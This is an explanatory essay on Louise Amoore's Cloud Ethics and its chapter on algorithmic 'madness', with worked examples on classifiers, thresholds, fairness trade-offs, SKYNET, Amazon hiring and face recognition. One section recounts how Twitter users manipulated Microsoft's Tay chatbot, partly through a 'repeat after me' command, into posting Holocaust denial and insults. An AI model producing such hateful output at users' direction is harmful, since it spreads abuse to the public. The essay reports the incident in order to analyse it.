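# Louise Amoore on the "madness" of algorithms in Cloud Ethics

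## What is Cloud Ethics, and what does Amoore mean by "madness"?

Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020) is about what machine learning does to ethics and politics. Machine learning programs take their settings from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. The fourth chapter, "The Madness of Algorithms: Aberration and Unreasonable Acts", deals with outputs that shock people, such as the racist messages of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Amoore thinks it is misleading to call these outputs glitches, as people usually do, because in her account they come from the same reasoning as the ordinary ones.

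Amoore is professor of political geography at Durham University in England. Her work on algorithms grew out of research on borders and security, including a 2006 article on biometric border controls and *The Politics of Possibility* (2013). She regards *Cloud Ethics* as a sequel to that book. From 2017 to 2023 she sat on the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, a committee that advises the Home Office, the British ministry for policing and immigration. She published *Cloud Ethics*, which is sceptical of ethical codes, during that time. Much of her material comes from fieldwork. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a public conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns, she recalls watching computer scientists adjust a model for an immigration team and interviewing surgeons who used "we" to mean themselves and the robot.

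The book has three parts of two chapters each. The first, "Condensation", opens with the cloud chamber, the apparatus in which the physicist Charles Wilson made the paths of subatomic particles visible as trails of vapour. Amoore uses it as an analogy for cloud computing, which also reveals patterns that nobody could otherwise see. The second chapter turns to neural networks and those surgeons. The second part, "Attribution", begins with authorship. Jeffery (2021) explains in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics* that Amoore compares code with literature: a novel keeps acquiring meanings after publication, and an algorithm keeps changing as new data adjust it, so neither has an author who controls all its effects. The chapter on madness comes next and builds on this argument. If no single author determines an output, a shocking output cannot simply be the author's mistake, so Amoore needs another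 explanation. The third part, "Ethics", draws out the consequences in one chapter on doubt and another on strategies.

### How a learned classifier works

Amoore usually says "algorithm" where an engineer would say "model", meaning a program whose numerical settings come from data. Many of the models she discusses are classifiers, which sort things into kinds, as a spam filter sorts email.

Suppose the filter checks three features of each email: whether the sender is missing from the address book, how many links the message contains, and whether the word "prize" appears. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much it counts. The weights are 1.5 for an unknown sender, 0.5 for each link and 2 for "prize". The filter adds these to a starting value of −3, which is negative because most mail is harmless. An email from an unknown sender with one link and the word "prize" therefore gets a sum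 of −3 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum, converts this to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.73. The filter sends an email to the spam folder if its score is above a set threshold, so this one goes to spam if the threshold is 0.7 but reaches the inbox if it is 0.9.

A program sets the weights during training. It scores thousands of emails that people have already labelled, 1 for spam and 0 for the rest, and compares each score with its label. If the email above was spam, its score is 0.27 too low. This gap is a training error, and the program uses it to adjust the settings in the direction that would have shrunk it. Adding a tenth of the gap to the starting value and to each of the three weights raises the score to 0.75. Many thousands of such adjustments produce a working filter.

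A wrong decision in use is different. Suppose a cousin writes from a new address, with one link, about a prize she won at school. Her email has the same features as the spam, so it gets the same score, and with the threshold at 0.7 it goes to the spam folder. If it also gave the date of a funeral, the wrong decision causes harm, even though the filter calculated every step correctly. Raising the threshold would let the cousin's email through but also more spam, and no fact about the email determines which matters more.

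Amoore's own example has higher stakes. In a conversation published by UNSW Centre for Ideas, she imagines police running face recognition on a protest. The model returns a number such as 0.67, and somebody has had to argue about how high the number must be before a face in the crowd becomes a person of interest. Models of this sort are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums. Anyone can see why the cousin's email went astray, because only three weights were involved. But Amoore points out in *Thinking with Algorithms* that an image-recognition network has many millions of settings, more than its designer can meaningfully observe. In Eurozine's *The politics of artificial intelligence*, she describes engineers who spoke of "playing with" a model until its output converged on the target, and adds that a tiny change to the weights in one layer can shift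 the output dramatically.

### The view Amoore opposes

Amoore argues against the view that an algorithm is reasonable by default. On this view, a bad output is a departure from the algorithm's normal working and has a cause that somebody can find, such as a mistake in the code, lopsided data or a careless designer. Engineers can then remove the cause, or a rule can require them to. Jeffery finds this view in press coverage of Tay, which treated the chatbot's hate speech as an aberration from an otherwise acceptable norm. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, finds it in the responses of technology companies, which call the bias a glitch and promise a tweak when someone shows that a system treats a group unjustly.

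There are good reasons to hold this view. Ordinary software does fail this way, and programmers fix it by finding the faulty line. Learned models can often be fixed in a similar way. If the spam filter's training emails included very few from relatives with new addresses, adding more might well keep the cousin's email out of spam. The view also makes it somebody's job to look for the cause, which matters to whoever was harmed.

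Amoore's first reply concerns what an algorithm is. Guha explains that people who expect to cut out the bad step imagine an algorithm as a logical series of steps. In a neural network, the output depends mostly on the relations among the parts, and removing one part may not correct the others. This happens on a small scale in the spam filter, where removing the feature that counts links would lead training to settle on different weights for the other two. In *Thinking with Algorithms*, Amoore quotes the theorist Luciana Parisi, who calls machine learning the inverse of programming. The engineer starts from the output she wants and searches for an algorithm that produces it.

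This is a reason not to look for the fault in a line of code. It is a weaker argument against the opposing view as a whole, since an engineer who repairs the training data never assumed that a single step was at fault. To answer that engineer, Amoore needs the stronger claim that a model that works well still contains what people object to when it works badly. In *For cloud ethics*, Lei and Moya Rosado show Amoore challenging this engineer's view when they quote her on the assumption that errors "can be tamed with correct diagnosis and repair".

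### Encoded ethics and cloud ethics

Amoore uses the term "encoded ethics" for the attempt to make algorithms ethical through rules and codes that restrain what they do. For example, a rule could forbid a visa model to use an applicant's nationality, or require a named official to approve each refusal. Lei and Moya Rosado read Amoore as saying that such rules assume there is a rational process to protect and a person who can answer for any breach of the rules.

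Amoore's alternative, cloud ethics, starts from the idea that neither people nor algorithms can ever decide with full knowledge. Guha traces the underlying distinction between morality and ethics to Gilles Deleuze's reading of Spinoza, in which morality is a code that exists before a case comes up, while ethics concerns particular encounters and the relations that form in them. A cloud ethicist would therefore ask the visa model's owners what other outputs were possible, how they chose the threshold, and whose records the model was trained on to identify risky applicants.

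That last question shows what Amoore means by "ethicopolitical", a word she uses for questions about how people relate to themselves and one another, and about which futures stay open to them. In her conversation with Johns she gives an example from immigration. Some systems group applicants into clusters and adjust the boundary between safe and risky as records accumulate, so the data of a person who gets a visa help set the boundary that excludes a later applicant they have never met. Rules about privacy and consent don't quite describe this connection, but Amoore thinks it is political because one person's past now limits another's future. She calls the general pattern a "double political foreclosure". The model first reduces many possibilities to a single output, and institutions then act on that output in advance, so that some of the other possibilities can no longer happen.

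A "partial account" is an incomplete explanation of how an output came about, and Amoore thinks no human or machine can give any other kind. The spam filter's owner can list the features, the weights and the score, but she cannot fully explain why a link counts for 0.5, because that depends on thousands of strangers' emails and other people's decisions about what to label as spam. People cannot fully explain themselves either. Amoore writes of "the opacity, partiality, and illegibility of all forms of giving an account", a phrase that recalls Judith Butler's *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005), and McElroy, in *Cloud Ethics review*, lists Butler among the thinkers Amoore frequently draws on.

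In her response to five commentaries on the book, which Dwyer and O'Grady gathered in *AAG Book Review*, Amoore denies that this is an excuse for saying nothing. She replies that people can still call on an algorithm to give partial accounts of the conditions from which it emerged, and that doing so adds to the places where they can raise a political question. She rejects the hope of a clear-sighted account that would settle the matter, and admits that this feels "like a kind of heresy".

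### Madness as a term about reasoning

Amoore uses "madness" to describe how algorithms reason, not to diagnose a mental illness, and she does not claim that machines have minds. Dwyer, in his commentary in Dwyer and O'Grady, says that algorithms are not mad and that they proceed logically to a decision. In words that Guha quotes, Amoore means "the forms of unreason folded into a calculative rationality". The calculation reduces many possibilities to one, and nothing inside it can fully justify that step. A score of 0.73 leaves some doubt about whether the cousin's email is spam, but the doubt no longer shows once the email is in the spam folder.

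Her prose does not always keep the distinction clear. Till Straube, another contributor to that forum, notes that she often attributes human-like reasoning to the algorithm, as when she describes it as full of doubt yet indifferent when it decides. He finds the device productive, but it also makes it easier to forget that the doubt is a matter of numbers and the people who read them.

Amoore's use of "madness" draws on two philosophical ideas. In *Louise Amoore*, a German review of the book, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2021) trace the word to Michel Foucault's *History of Madness*, published in French in 1961. Its central episode is what Foucault called the great confinement. A royal edict founded the Hôpital Général in Paris in 1656, and it soon held thousands of people, including beggars, libertines and the unemployed as well as the insane. Foucault thought the inmates had little in common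 except that they offended a new idea of order. He argued that an age defines reason by deciding whom and what to exclude as unreason. He saw the same exclusion in Descartes, who wonders in the *Meditations* whether he can doubt his own body, remarks that only madmen do so, and moves on.

Amoore takes from this the idea that a company that calls one output an aberration also certifies the rest of what its system does as reasonable. But as O'Grady points out in his commentary, Foucault's account fits machine learning imperfectly. Foucault describes a reason that expels its opposite, whereas machine learning takes mistakes back in and uses them for further development. In the spam filter, for example, training uses the error of 0.27 to adjust the weights.

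The other idea comes from Jacques Derrida, who took up the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's line that the instant of decision is madness. Derrida used it as the epigraph to "Cogito and the History of Madness", a 1963 lecture on Foucault's book, and quoted it again in "Force of Law", an essay that began as a lecture in 1989. Amoore's charge that people "disavow the madness that haunts all decisions", which Dwyer quotes from the chapter, plainly echoes it. The 1963 lecture seems the more likely source, since it responds to the book from which she takes the rest of the idea. It also fits her argument better than Foucault does on the point O'Grady raises, because Derrida denied that Descartes had expelled madness at all and held that thought carries the possibility of madness with it.

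"Force of Law" gives the fuller argument about deciding. A judge ought to learn everything about the facts and the law that bears on the case. But if the rule then determined the verdict, Derrida says, the judge would be a calculating machine, and nobody would call such a judge free or responsible. In a real decision, the judge has to reach a verdict that knowledge does not settle, and that learning more facts would not settle either.

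Derrida's example is a problem for Amoore because he uses the calculating machine to illustrate something that does not decide. Maschewski and Nosthoff make a similar objection, that she risks a category mistake. They argue that undecidability belongs to a subject who must bear responsibility for deciding what cannot be settled, and that an algorithm bears no responsibility. I think a defender of Amoore would have to grant this about the spam filter, which does not experience the cousin's email as a dilemma. But the people who chose 0.7 over 0.9 did make a decision in Derrida's sense, because they had to weigh losing wanted emails against letting in unwanted ones, and no calculation could settle how to trade one against the other. The objection therefore weakens the phrase "the madness of algorithms" more than the claim that such a decision lies behind every output that somebody acts on.

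## How does Amoore argue that errors are part of how algorithms reason?

Early in the chapter, Amoore discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the way young Americans chat, and Microsoft wanted it to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, it was denying the Holocaust and insulting a prominent game developer (Ingram, 2016), and Microsoft took it offline.

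Microsoft gave two explanations. In its first statement, which Ingram quotes, it called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A day later Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

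The first explanation is close to Amoore's because it attributes the bad replies to the same learning that produced the good ones. The second is the view she opposes, that outsiders had found a flaw in Tay and engineers could fix it. But Lee did not hold that view entirely, since he also wrote that AI systems learn from both good and bad interactions, and that developers have to test them with many people, often in public, to get them right.

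Amoore doubts that the flaw can be separated so neatly from the system. In a passage that McElroy quotes, she describes algorithms as "geared to profit from uncertainty", and therefore able to output things that nobody had said or anticipated. A chatbot limited to approved replies would never have embarrassed Microsoft, but few people would have wanted to talk to it. Tay was interesting because it could produce sentences that nobody had written for it, and the same ability let it produce vile sentences as well as witty ones. McElroy adds that Amoore treats such moments as an algorithm giving an account of itself. Presumably Amoore means that the vile sentences revealed what Tay would absorb and repeat, which friendly chat would have left hidden.

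Tay is a weaker example than it looks, because some of its worst posts may have involved no learning. Tay repeated users' words when they told it to "repeat after me". In a 2016 article kept by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. Copying on command is not unreasonable, and removing the command would have been an ordinary repair. *Tay AI Chatbot*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, leaves open whether Microsoft built in the command or Tay learned it.

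Other posts fit Amoore's argument better. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody seems to have dictated that sentence. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) distinguishes dictated posts from "organic" ones, but notes that Microsoft did not disclose the exact vulnerability, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the behaviour came from learning. Tay does support the more modest claim that a system built to produce unanticipated sentences can produce hateful ones.

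### Machines as a cure for human error

Amoore asks why people expect algorithms to be reasonable. According to *For cloud ethics*, she traces the expectation to the years after the Second World War, when intelligent machines seemed to be the remedy for the "human propensity for frenzied miscalculation". Straube, in the forum that Dwyer and O'Grady edited, notes that on the same page Amoore draws parallels between the pathological brain and algorithmic reasoning, with reference to cybernetics, the science of control and feedback in animals and machines.

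Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, had already likened the breakdown of machines to the breakdown of minds. The chapter on psychopathology in his *Cybernetics* (1948) compares some mental disorders to a computing machine stuck in a circular process, and considers what an operator might do about it, such as clearing the machine or shaking it.

In her conversation for UNSW Centre for Ideas, Amoore also describes a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which the mathematician Alan Turing, a philosopher, a neurosurgeon and others considered what a machine would have to do to count as thinking. She says they could agree that it would have to learn something beyond what people had taught it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the hope for a cure, because the machine's teachers can't be sure they will like what else it learns.

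Amoore concludes that algorithms are "always already unreasonable". *For cloud ethics* explains this by their indifference to context. An algorithm works on data in mathematical form, which carries no meaning. When Tay wrote that the Holocaust was made up, it presumably had no idea what the Holocaust was, but it understood its harmless replies no better. This is a good argument against treating only the bad replies as a breakdown, although it applies better to Tay and the spam filter than to current language models, which can explain what the Holocaust was and why denying it is a lie.

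Guha also argues on Amoore's behalf that because machine learning algorithms have to perform under uncertainty, irrationality is a precondition of their rationality. This doesn't follow, because an insurer who doesn't know which houses will burn down this year can still rationally base premiums on how often houses burn. If acting without certainty were enough for madness, every weather forecast would be mad, and calling Tay mad wouldn't distinguish it from a weather forecast. Amoore needs something more specific than uncertainty, and she has two candidates, the role that error plays in learning and the step from a calculation to a decision.

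### What an error does in training

A model with a single weight is enough to show the first of these. It multiplies an input x by its weight w to get a prediction. If x is 2, w is 0.5 and the target y is 3, the prediction is 1, which is too low by 2.

Engineers turn this gap into a number called the loss, here ½(wx − y)², which comes to 2. The program then calculates the slope, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The slope is (wx − y)x, or −2 × 2 = −4, and the minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. The program multiplies the slope by a step size the engineer chose, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. So w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the prediction moves from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 0.72. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the prediction is within 0.02 of the target.

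If the first prediction had been exactly 3, the slope would have been zero and the weight would not have moved. In this sense Amoore is right that error belongs to the algorithm's reasoning, because this kind of learning needs a difference between the prediction and the target. Guha reports that Amoore makes this point in the first part of the book, where she treats error and failure as a condition for the algorithm to operate at all.

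But training uses errors to reduce them. Jeffery goes too far when she summarises Amoore as showing that algorithms' unreasonable outputs are "necessary for their correct functioning". A model needs errors to learn during training, at least until it fits its data, but it doesn't need to make wrong decisions in use. A spam filter doesn't have to lose anyone's email to sort the rest, and engineers often keep a model's weights fixed after release, so errors in use don't change it. Tay makes the two kinds of error easy to confuse because Microsoft wanted it to learn from the public while talking to them, so mistakes that would normally have stayed in a laboratory appeared as insults on Twitter.

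A second training example supports Amoore's argument better than the first. Suppose the input 2 appears twice in the data, once with the target 3 and once with the target 1. No weight can fit both, so training settles on w = 1, which predicts 2 and is wrong by 1 each time. The spam filter had the same problem with the cousin's email. The error remains even after training has found the best weight, and no faulty line of code explains it. An engineer could still add a feature that distinguishes the two cases, if one exists and somebody has recorded it.

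Many experts would accept this much. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that they would call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning as readily as bugs, and that even the most robust models report imperfect accuracy. It also describes failures in which the model's premise is wrong. A model trained to pick out criminals by their physical characteristics might do better than chance, but conclusions drawn from its false premise would still be unsound. This partly supports Amoore, since such a model can be objectionable when it is working well, but it also counts against her, because a false premise is a mistake that a particular person made and could have avoided.

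The weight update does not check whether 3 was the right target. If somebody typed 3 by mistake, the program still moves towards 3. This limitation bears on O'Grady's suggestion that an algorithm's truth increasingly consists in satisfying its own functioning, which he even calls a kind of narcissism. The word is unfortunate, since whoever supplied the targets set the standard from outside the program. But he is right that a shrinking error shows only that the model agrees more closely with its targets, which may be poor evidence about the world.

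### Error as wandering

Amoore also argues from the word "error" itself, which comes from the Latin *errare*, to wander. Straube lists her move from error to errant to travelling as one of several wordplays, along with "weight" and "wait". On this reading, an algorithm that errs has strayed from a path, and Amoore questions whether there was ever a correct path for engineers to return it to.

The image of wandering fits training only loosely. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction in the example moves straight toward its target of 3. With a step size of 0.6 it does wander, jumping from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, each time landing further from 3. Engineers would regard that as a failed training run and choose a smaller step. In large networks the path is less direct, because each update usually relies on a small sample of the data, but the steps are still meant to lower the loss. The etymology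 does fit in that nobody knows beforehand which settings training will arrive at.

Straube admires Amoore's style but asks how much of it is a way of writing and how much is a deliberate method. In her reply, Amoore grants that using ambiguities and juxtapositions to study machine learning carries a risk. She defends the practice with the example of "bias". During her fieldwork she heard computer scientists use the word for something productive, which surprised her and led her to revisit what social scientists mean by it.

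This is a good defence of listening to how people use words. It works for "bias" because computer scientists use that word in a second sense, but they don't use "error" to mean wandering. The Latin root can suggest a question about training, though answering it requires examining the training procedure.

Straube's other reservation is about Amoore's use of human terms to describe algorithms. He thinks this language helps readers form a "curious intellectual empathy" with the algorithm, but that it reaches its limits when she describes doubt as embodied in an algorithm's learning, because she never says what body she has in mind. When Amoore discusses embodiment in her reply, she shifts the focus somewhat, to people who live with the weight of algorithmic decisions.

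### The decision behind a single output

At the end of the chapter, Amoore moves from error to decision. Her remark about the madness that "haunts all decisions" applies to people as much as to algorithms. In a sentence that Guha quotes, she then locates the madness of algorithms in "reducing the multiplicity of potentials into a single output", and she denies that it lies in the moral failure of a designer or statistician. Her argument applies even when the output is correct, because a correct output has also closed off alternatives.

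Suppose a government wants to find 100 dangerous people in a population of 1,000,000 and has a model that scores everyone. With a high threshold, it finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, about 1,000 people. With a lower threshold, it finds 90 but wrongly flags 1%, about 10,000 people. Roughly one flagged person in 21 is dangerous at the high threshold, compared with roughly one in 112 at the lower one. The lower threshold catches 40 more dangerous people but wrongly flags about 9,000 more people who aren't, or about 225 for each additional dangerous person caught.

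Neither threshold is a malfunction, and the model can't determine which is better. An official could give it a rule, for instance that missing one dangerous person is as bad as flagging 300 innocent ones, which would favour the lower threshold. But the official would then have made the decision by choosing 300. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99% of the population. The need to choose is the best support for Amoore's conclusion, because it means somebody has chosen the amount of error, even though the output is only a list of names.

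Even so, the example doesn't show that any particular false accusation was unavoidable, because the trade-off holds only for this model with these data. A better model might find 90 people and wrongly flag only 1,000, and the government could also choose not to run the system. Dwyer argues in his commentary that adjusting thresholds can't resolve the political problem, since an algorithm's purpose is to condense something incalculable into something people can act on. He may be right that no threshold is neutral, but the choice still matters because it determines whether 9,000 people are flagged.

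In the book, Amoore discusses a real search of this kind, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme, which used phone records from Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. The model was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about a phone, such as how often its owner travels or switches it off, and the trees' combined votes give the score. If 70 out of 100 trees vote "courier", the score is 0.7, which doesn't show why the other 30 voted differently. In her reply to the forum, Amoore says such branching paths "could always have been otherwise".

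According to the agency's own slides, which The Intercept published in 2015, one version of the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of people when set to miss half of the couriers. At that rate, the roughly 55 million phones mentioned in the slides would produce about 99,000 false alarms. A version trained with additional phones from the agency's intelligence reports lowered the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 false alarms. These figures deserve some caution because the agency had only seven known couriers to test with, very few for estimating how many a model misses.

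One person with a high score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. A journalist who interviews militants can leave much the same trail in phone records as a courier who works for them. Zaidan's score therefore looks like a result of the model working normally, as Amoore would expect. The fall in the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008% counts against her view, since better training data apparently removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms without causing the model to miss more couriers.

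Dwyer and O'Grady's introduction connects SKYNET with "kill lists". The slides describe a search for couriers and don't establish that a score alone ever put anyone on such a list. Somebody had to decide what a score would justify before it could lead to a listing, and the false alarm rate doesn't show who decided or how.

### Models that write many different texts

Amoore wrote the book before ChatGPT, as the political theorist Elke Schwarz points out in a review quoted by Duke University Press, and "a single output" describes a classifier better than a chatbot. A spam filter gives each email one score, which stays the same if the filter runs again, whereas a language model can answer the same question in many ways.

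A language model generates text one small piece at a time. Suppose it has written "The visa was" and gives "refused" a probability of 0.6, "granted" 0.3 and "late" 0.1. A sampling program draws one of the three at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and the model then calculates probabilities for what comes next. The reduction of many possibilities to one that Amoore describes still happens, hundreds of times on a page, but a user who asks again may get "granted", an alternative that a classifier would not have shown.

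In *Algorithmic Creativity, Deception, and Delirium*, de Freitas (2026) gives a different philosophical account of where the madness in these models lies. She takes from Deleuze the idea of a delirium inside thought, in which imagination runs ahead and perception corrects it, and applies it to generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator. One network turns random numbers into pictures, a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. The first faces generated are absurd, but later ones can pass for photographs.

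De Freitas finds delirium in producing possibilities, whereas Amoore finds madness in reducing them to one. Tay's remark about Gervais and Hitler is easier to understand as delirium in de Freitas's sense, since nobody objected that it excluded other replies.

Amoore has since changed her emphasis. In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo, Jacobsen and Rella (2024) argue that generativity means more than producing text or images. A generative model estimates the distribution underlying its data, roughly what tends to occur and what tends to occur together, and institutions can then treat the world as if it followed that distribution. A hundred different answers about visa applicants may all come from the same estimate of what applicants are like. On this account, the narrowing happens before anyone asks a question, and asking again doesn't undo it.

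This is a better account of generative models than the formula in *Cloud Ethics*, but it is a different argument. The earlier formula still applies when an official asks a chatbot to summarise an asylum claim and files the first summary, though it applies less well when someone reads five drafts and throws them all away.

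## Can error and bias be fixed?

Amoore doubts that companies can keep their promises to repair models that treat people unjustly. She writes that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world" (quoted by Guha), so a model without any bias would not work. On the next page, she adds that algorithms can never "be neutral or without bias or prejudice" (quoted by Pip Thornton in the forum edited by Dwyer and O'Grady). She also argues that removing one step from a neural network may not correct the rest.

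Amazon's hiring tool is a good test of whether bias can be fixed, and Lei and Moya Rosado read it through Amoore in *For cloud ethics*. In 2014 Amazon began building a program to score job applicants. The program learned from the résumés the company had received over the previous ten years, most of them from men. About a year later the developers realised that it gave higher scores for masculine words such as "executed" and "captured", and lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that Amazon made the program neutral to particular terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool.

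Neutralising a few terms was not enough, because removing one feature changes the weights of the others, as deleting the link count would in the spam filter. If engineers remove "women's college" and retrain the program on the same résumés, it will rely more on whatever else distinguishes the applicants Amazon used to prefer, such as the word "captured" or the name of a sports team.

Lei and Moya Rosado conclude that the program had no information about any woman's competence, and that Amazon treated the sexist results as an isolated fault without questioning how it wanted to hire people. They warn that a tool corrected for bias against women may still be unfair to ethnic minorities. But they admit that their approach leaves "nothing clear regarding organizational practice".

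The Amazon case shows less about repair in general than they suggest. Amazon's engineers were trying to correct a program that had learned from a decade of applications, mostly from men. They could have trained it to predict something else, such as how well people did the job once hired, although that record would cover only people Amazon had chosen and might reflect their managers' prejudices. Amazon stopped using the program, which protected applicants from it, even if this did nothing about prejudiced recruiters.

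### Three meanings of "bias"

Much of the dispute comes from the word "bias". Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, distinguish inductive bias, sample bias and systemic bias. Inductive bias is an assumption that a model needs in order to generalise. For example, a program that has seen 1 paired with 2, and 2 paired with 4, needs an assumption to predict what goes with 3. The answer is 6 if it assumes a straight line, and 8 if it assumes that the second number doubles each time. Sample bias is a statistical skew in the data, such as when engineers train face recognition only on light-skinned people. Systemic bias is injustice in society that the data record, and a model can reproduce it as unjust treatment of a group even when the sample is complete.

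Amoore is right that a model needs assumptions, but it doesn't follow that it must treat some group unjustly, or that engineers can't reduce the injustice. Lei and Moya Rosado quote her remark that algorithms "must necessarily discriminate to have any traction in the world", where "discriminate" has a similar double meaning. A spam filter has to discriminate between emails, but that doesn't show that a hiring tool has to discriminate against women.

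The meanings are still connected, because a harmless rule can become unjust when people use it for a particular task. Stinson (2022) gives the example of alphabetical order in *Fuck the Algorithm*. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes before they had hired enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for school to start. Stinson also once supervised a university exam where alphabetical order had put almost only Asian students in one hall, but this harmed nobody because the hall was as good as the others.

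Stinson uses this example against engineers who blame the data for every injustice. The list of surnames in Toronto was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the injustice. But the school boards could have avoided it by drawing lots, or by waiting until they had enough teachers for everyone.

Another of Amoore's examples tests her inference more directly. The standard k-means method sorts points into clusters by placing a centre in each, to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centre. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group further away, the method can put two centres in the large group and none in the small one. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the quantity that the program minimises. The new version depends on an assumption about what makes a good cluster as much as the old one did, but it gives each group its own centre.

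Dwyer's commentary gives a more cautious version of Amoore's view, that adjusting the training data will never wholly resolve bias. This version is much easier to defend. Bridewell and colleagues describe how fixing one bias can introduce another. For example, engineers who notice that their data include too few poor households might add some from one convenient region. The model would then learn about poor households in that region and make mistakes about those elsewhere.

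Amoore deliberately questions the word "bias", and in her reply to the forum she asks what dangers come from assuming that an algorithm could be unbiased. One danger is that an owner whose system passes a fairness test will present it as harmless. She also argues that racialised violence far exceeds what "bias" covers. A face recognition system that was equally accurate for everyone could still help police follow people home from a protest.

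This warning is reasonable, but the ambiguity makes it harder to decide what to do. Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, accepts in the same forum that changing the code can't be the only response, but finds it "less clear" how Amoore's approach would address racial bias. Amoore replies that much work remains and that she has "only begun to map" how algorithms might carry the burden of their politics. The cause of an injustice matters to the person a model has treated unjustly, because a poor assumption, a skewed sample and an accurate record of past injustice each call for a different remedy.

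### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Amoore could find stronger support in mathematics than in the word "bias". In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these two findings can both be true and that, in these data, they are closely linked.

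Her proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and so measures how reliable a flag is. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. They always satisfy this equation:

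FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it flags 60% of those who reoffend (a TPR of 0.6). In the first group it flags 375 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 75 do not. Since 500 people in that group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 15%. In the second group it flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 30 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 3.75%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

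Somebody could lower the threshold for the second group until its false positive rate was also 15%. If the program still caught only 120 reoffenders, it would also flag 120 innocent people, and a flag in that group would be right only half the time. As long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no program can give both groups equally reliable flags, the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders.

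In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that matching the false positive rates while keeping the flags equally reliable for both groups would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let reliability differ, for instance by using separate thresholds.

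The base rates are themselves open to question. COMPAS researchers could count only reoffending that the authorities knew about. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

This supports Amoore's view that no technical adjustment can make a model neutral in every sense, because someone must choose which kind of fairness matters most. But repair can still help. If a better program raised PPV to 0.95 in the example and still caught 60% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to about 3.2% and 0.8%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the number of innocent people flagged in the first group would fall from 75 to about 16. Chouldechova herself opposes abandoning such tools, because many studies have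 found them more accurate than professional judgement.

### What happened when researchers tested face analysis

The best-known evidence that companies can reduce unjust differences comes from programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three such programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested updated versions on the same photographs of parliamentarians from African and European countries. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

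Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. The comparison suggests that public criticism prompted the repairs, though nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and the companies in the first audit could have tuned their products to the kind of photograph it used. The repairs are hard to reconcile with the idea that bias, in the sense of unequal performance, cannot be fixed.

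Newer figures come from NIST, the US standards agency, which tests programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. In the slide set *Face Recognition*, Grother (June 2026) uses two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to illustrate how much these programs have improved. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily.

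The differences between groups have not disappeared. Grother gives results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, using photographs of men aged roughly 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, more than 15 times as often.

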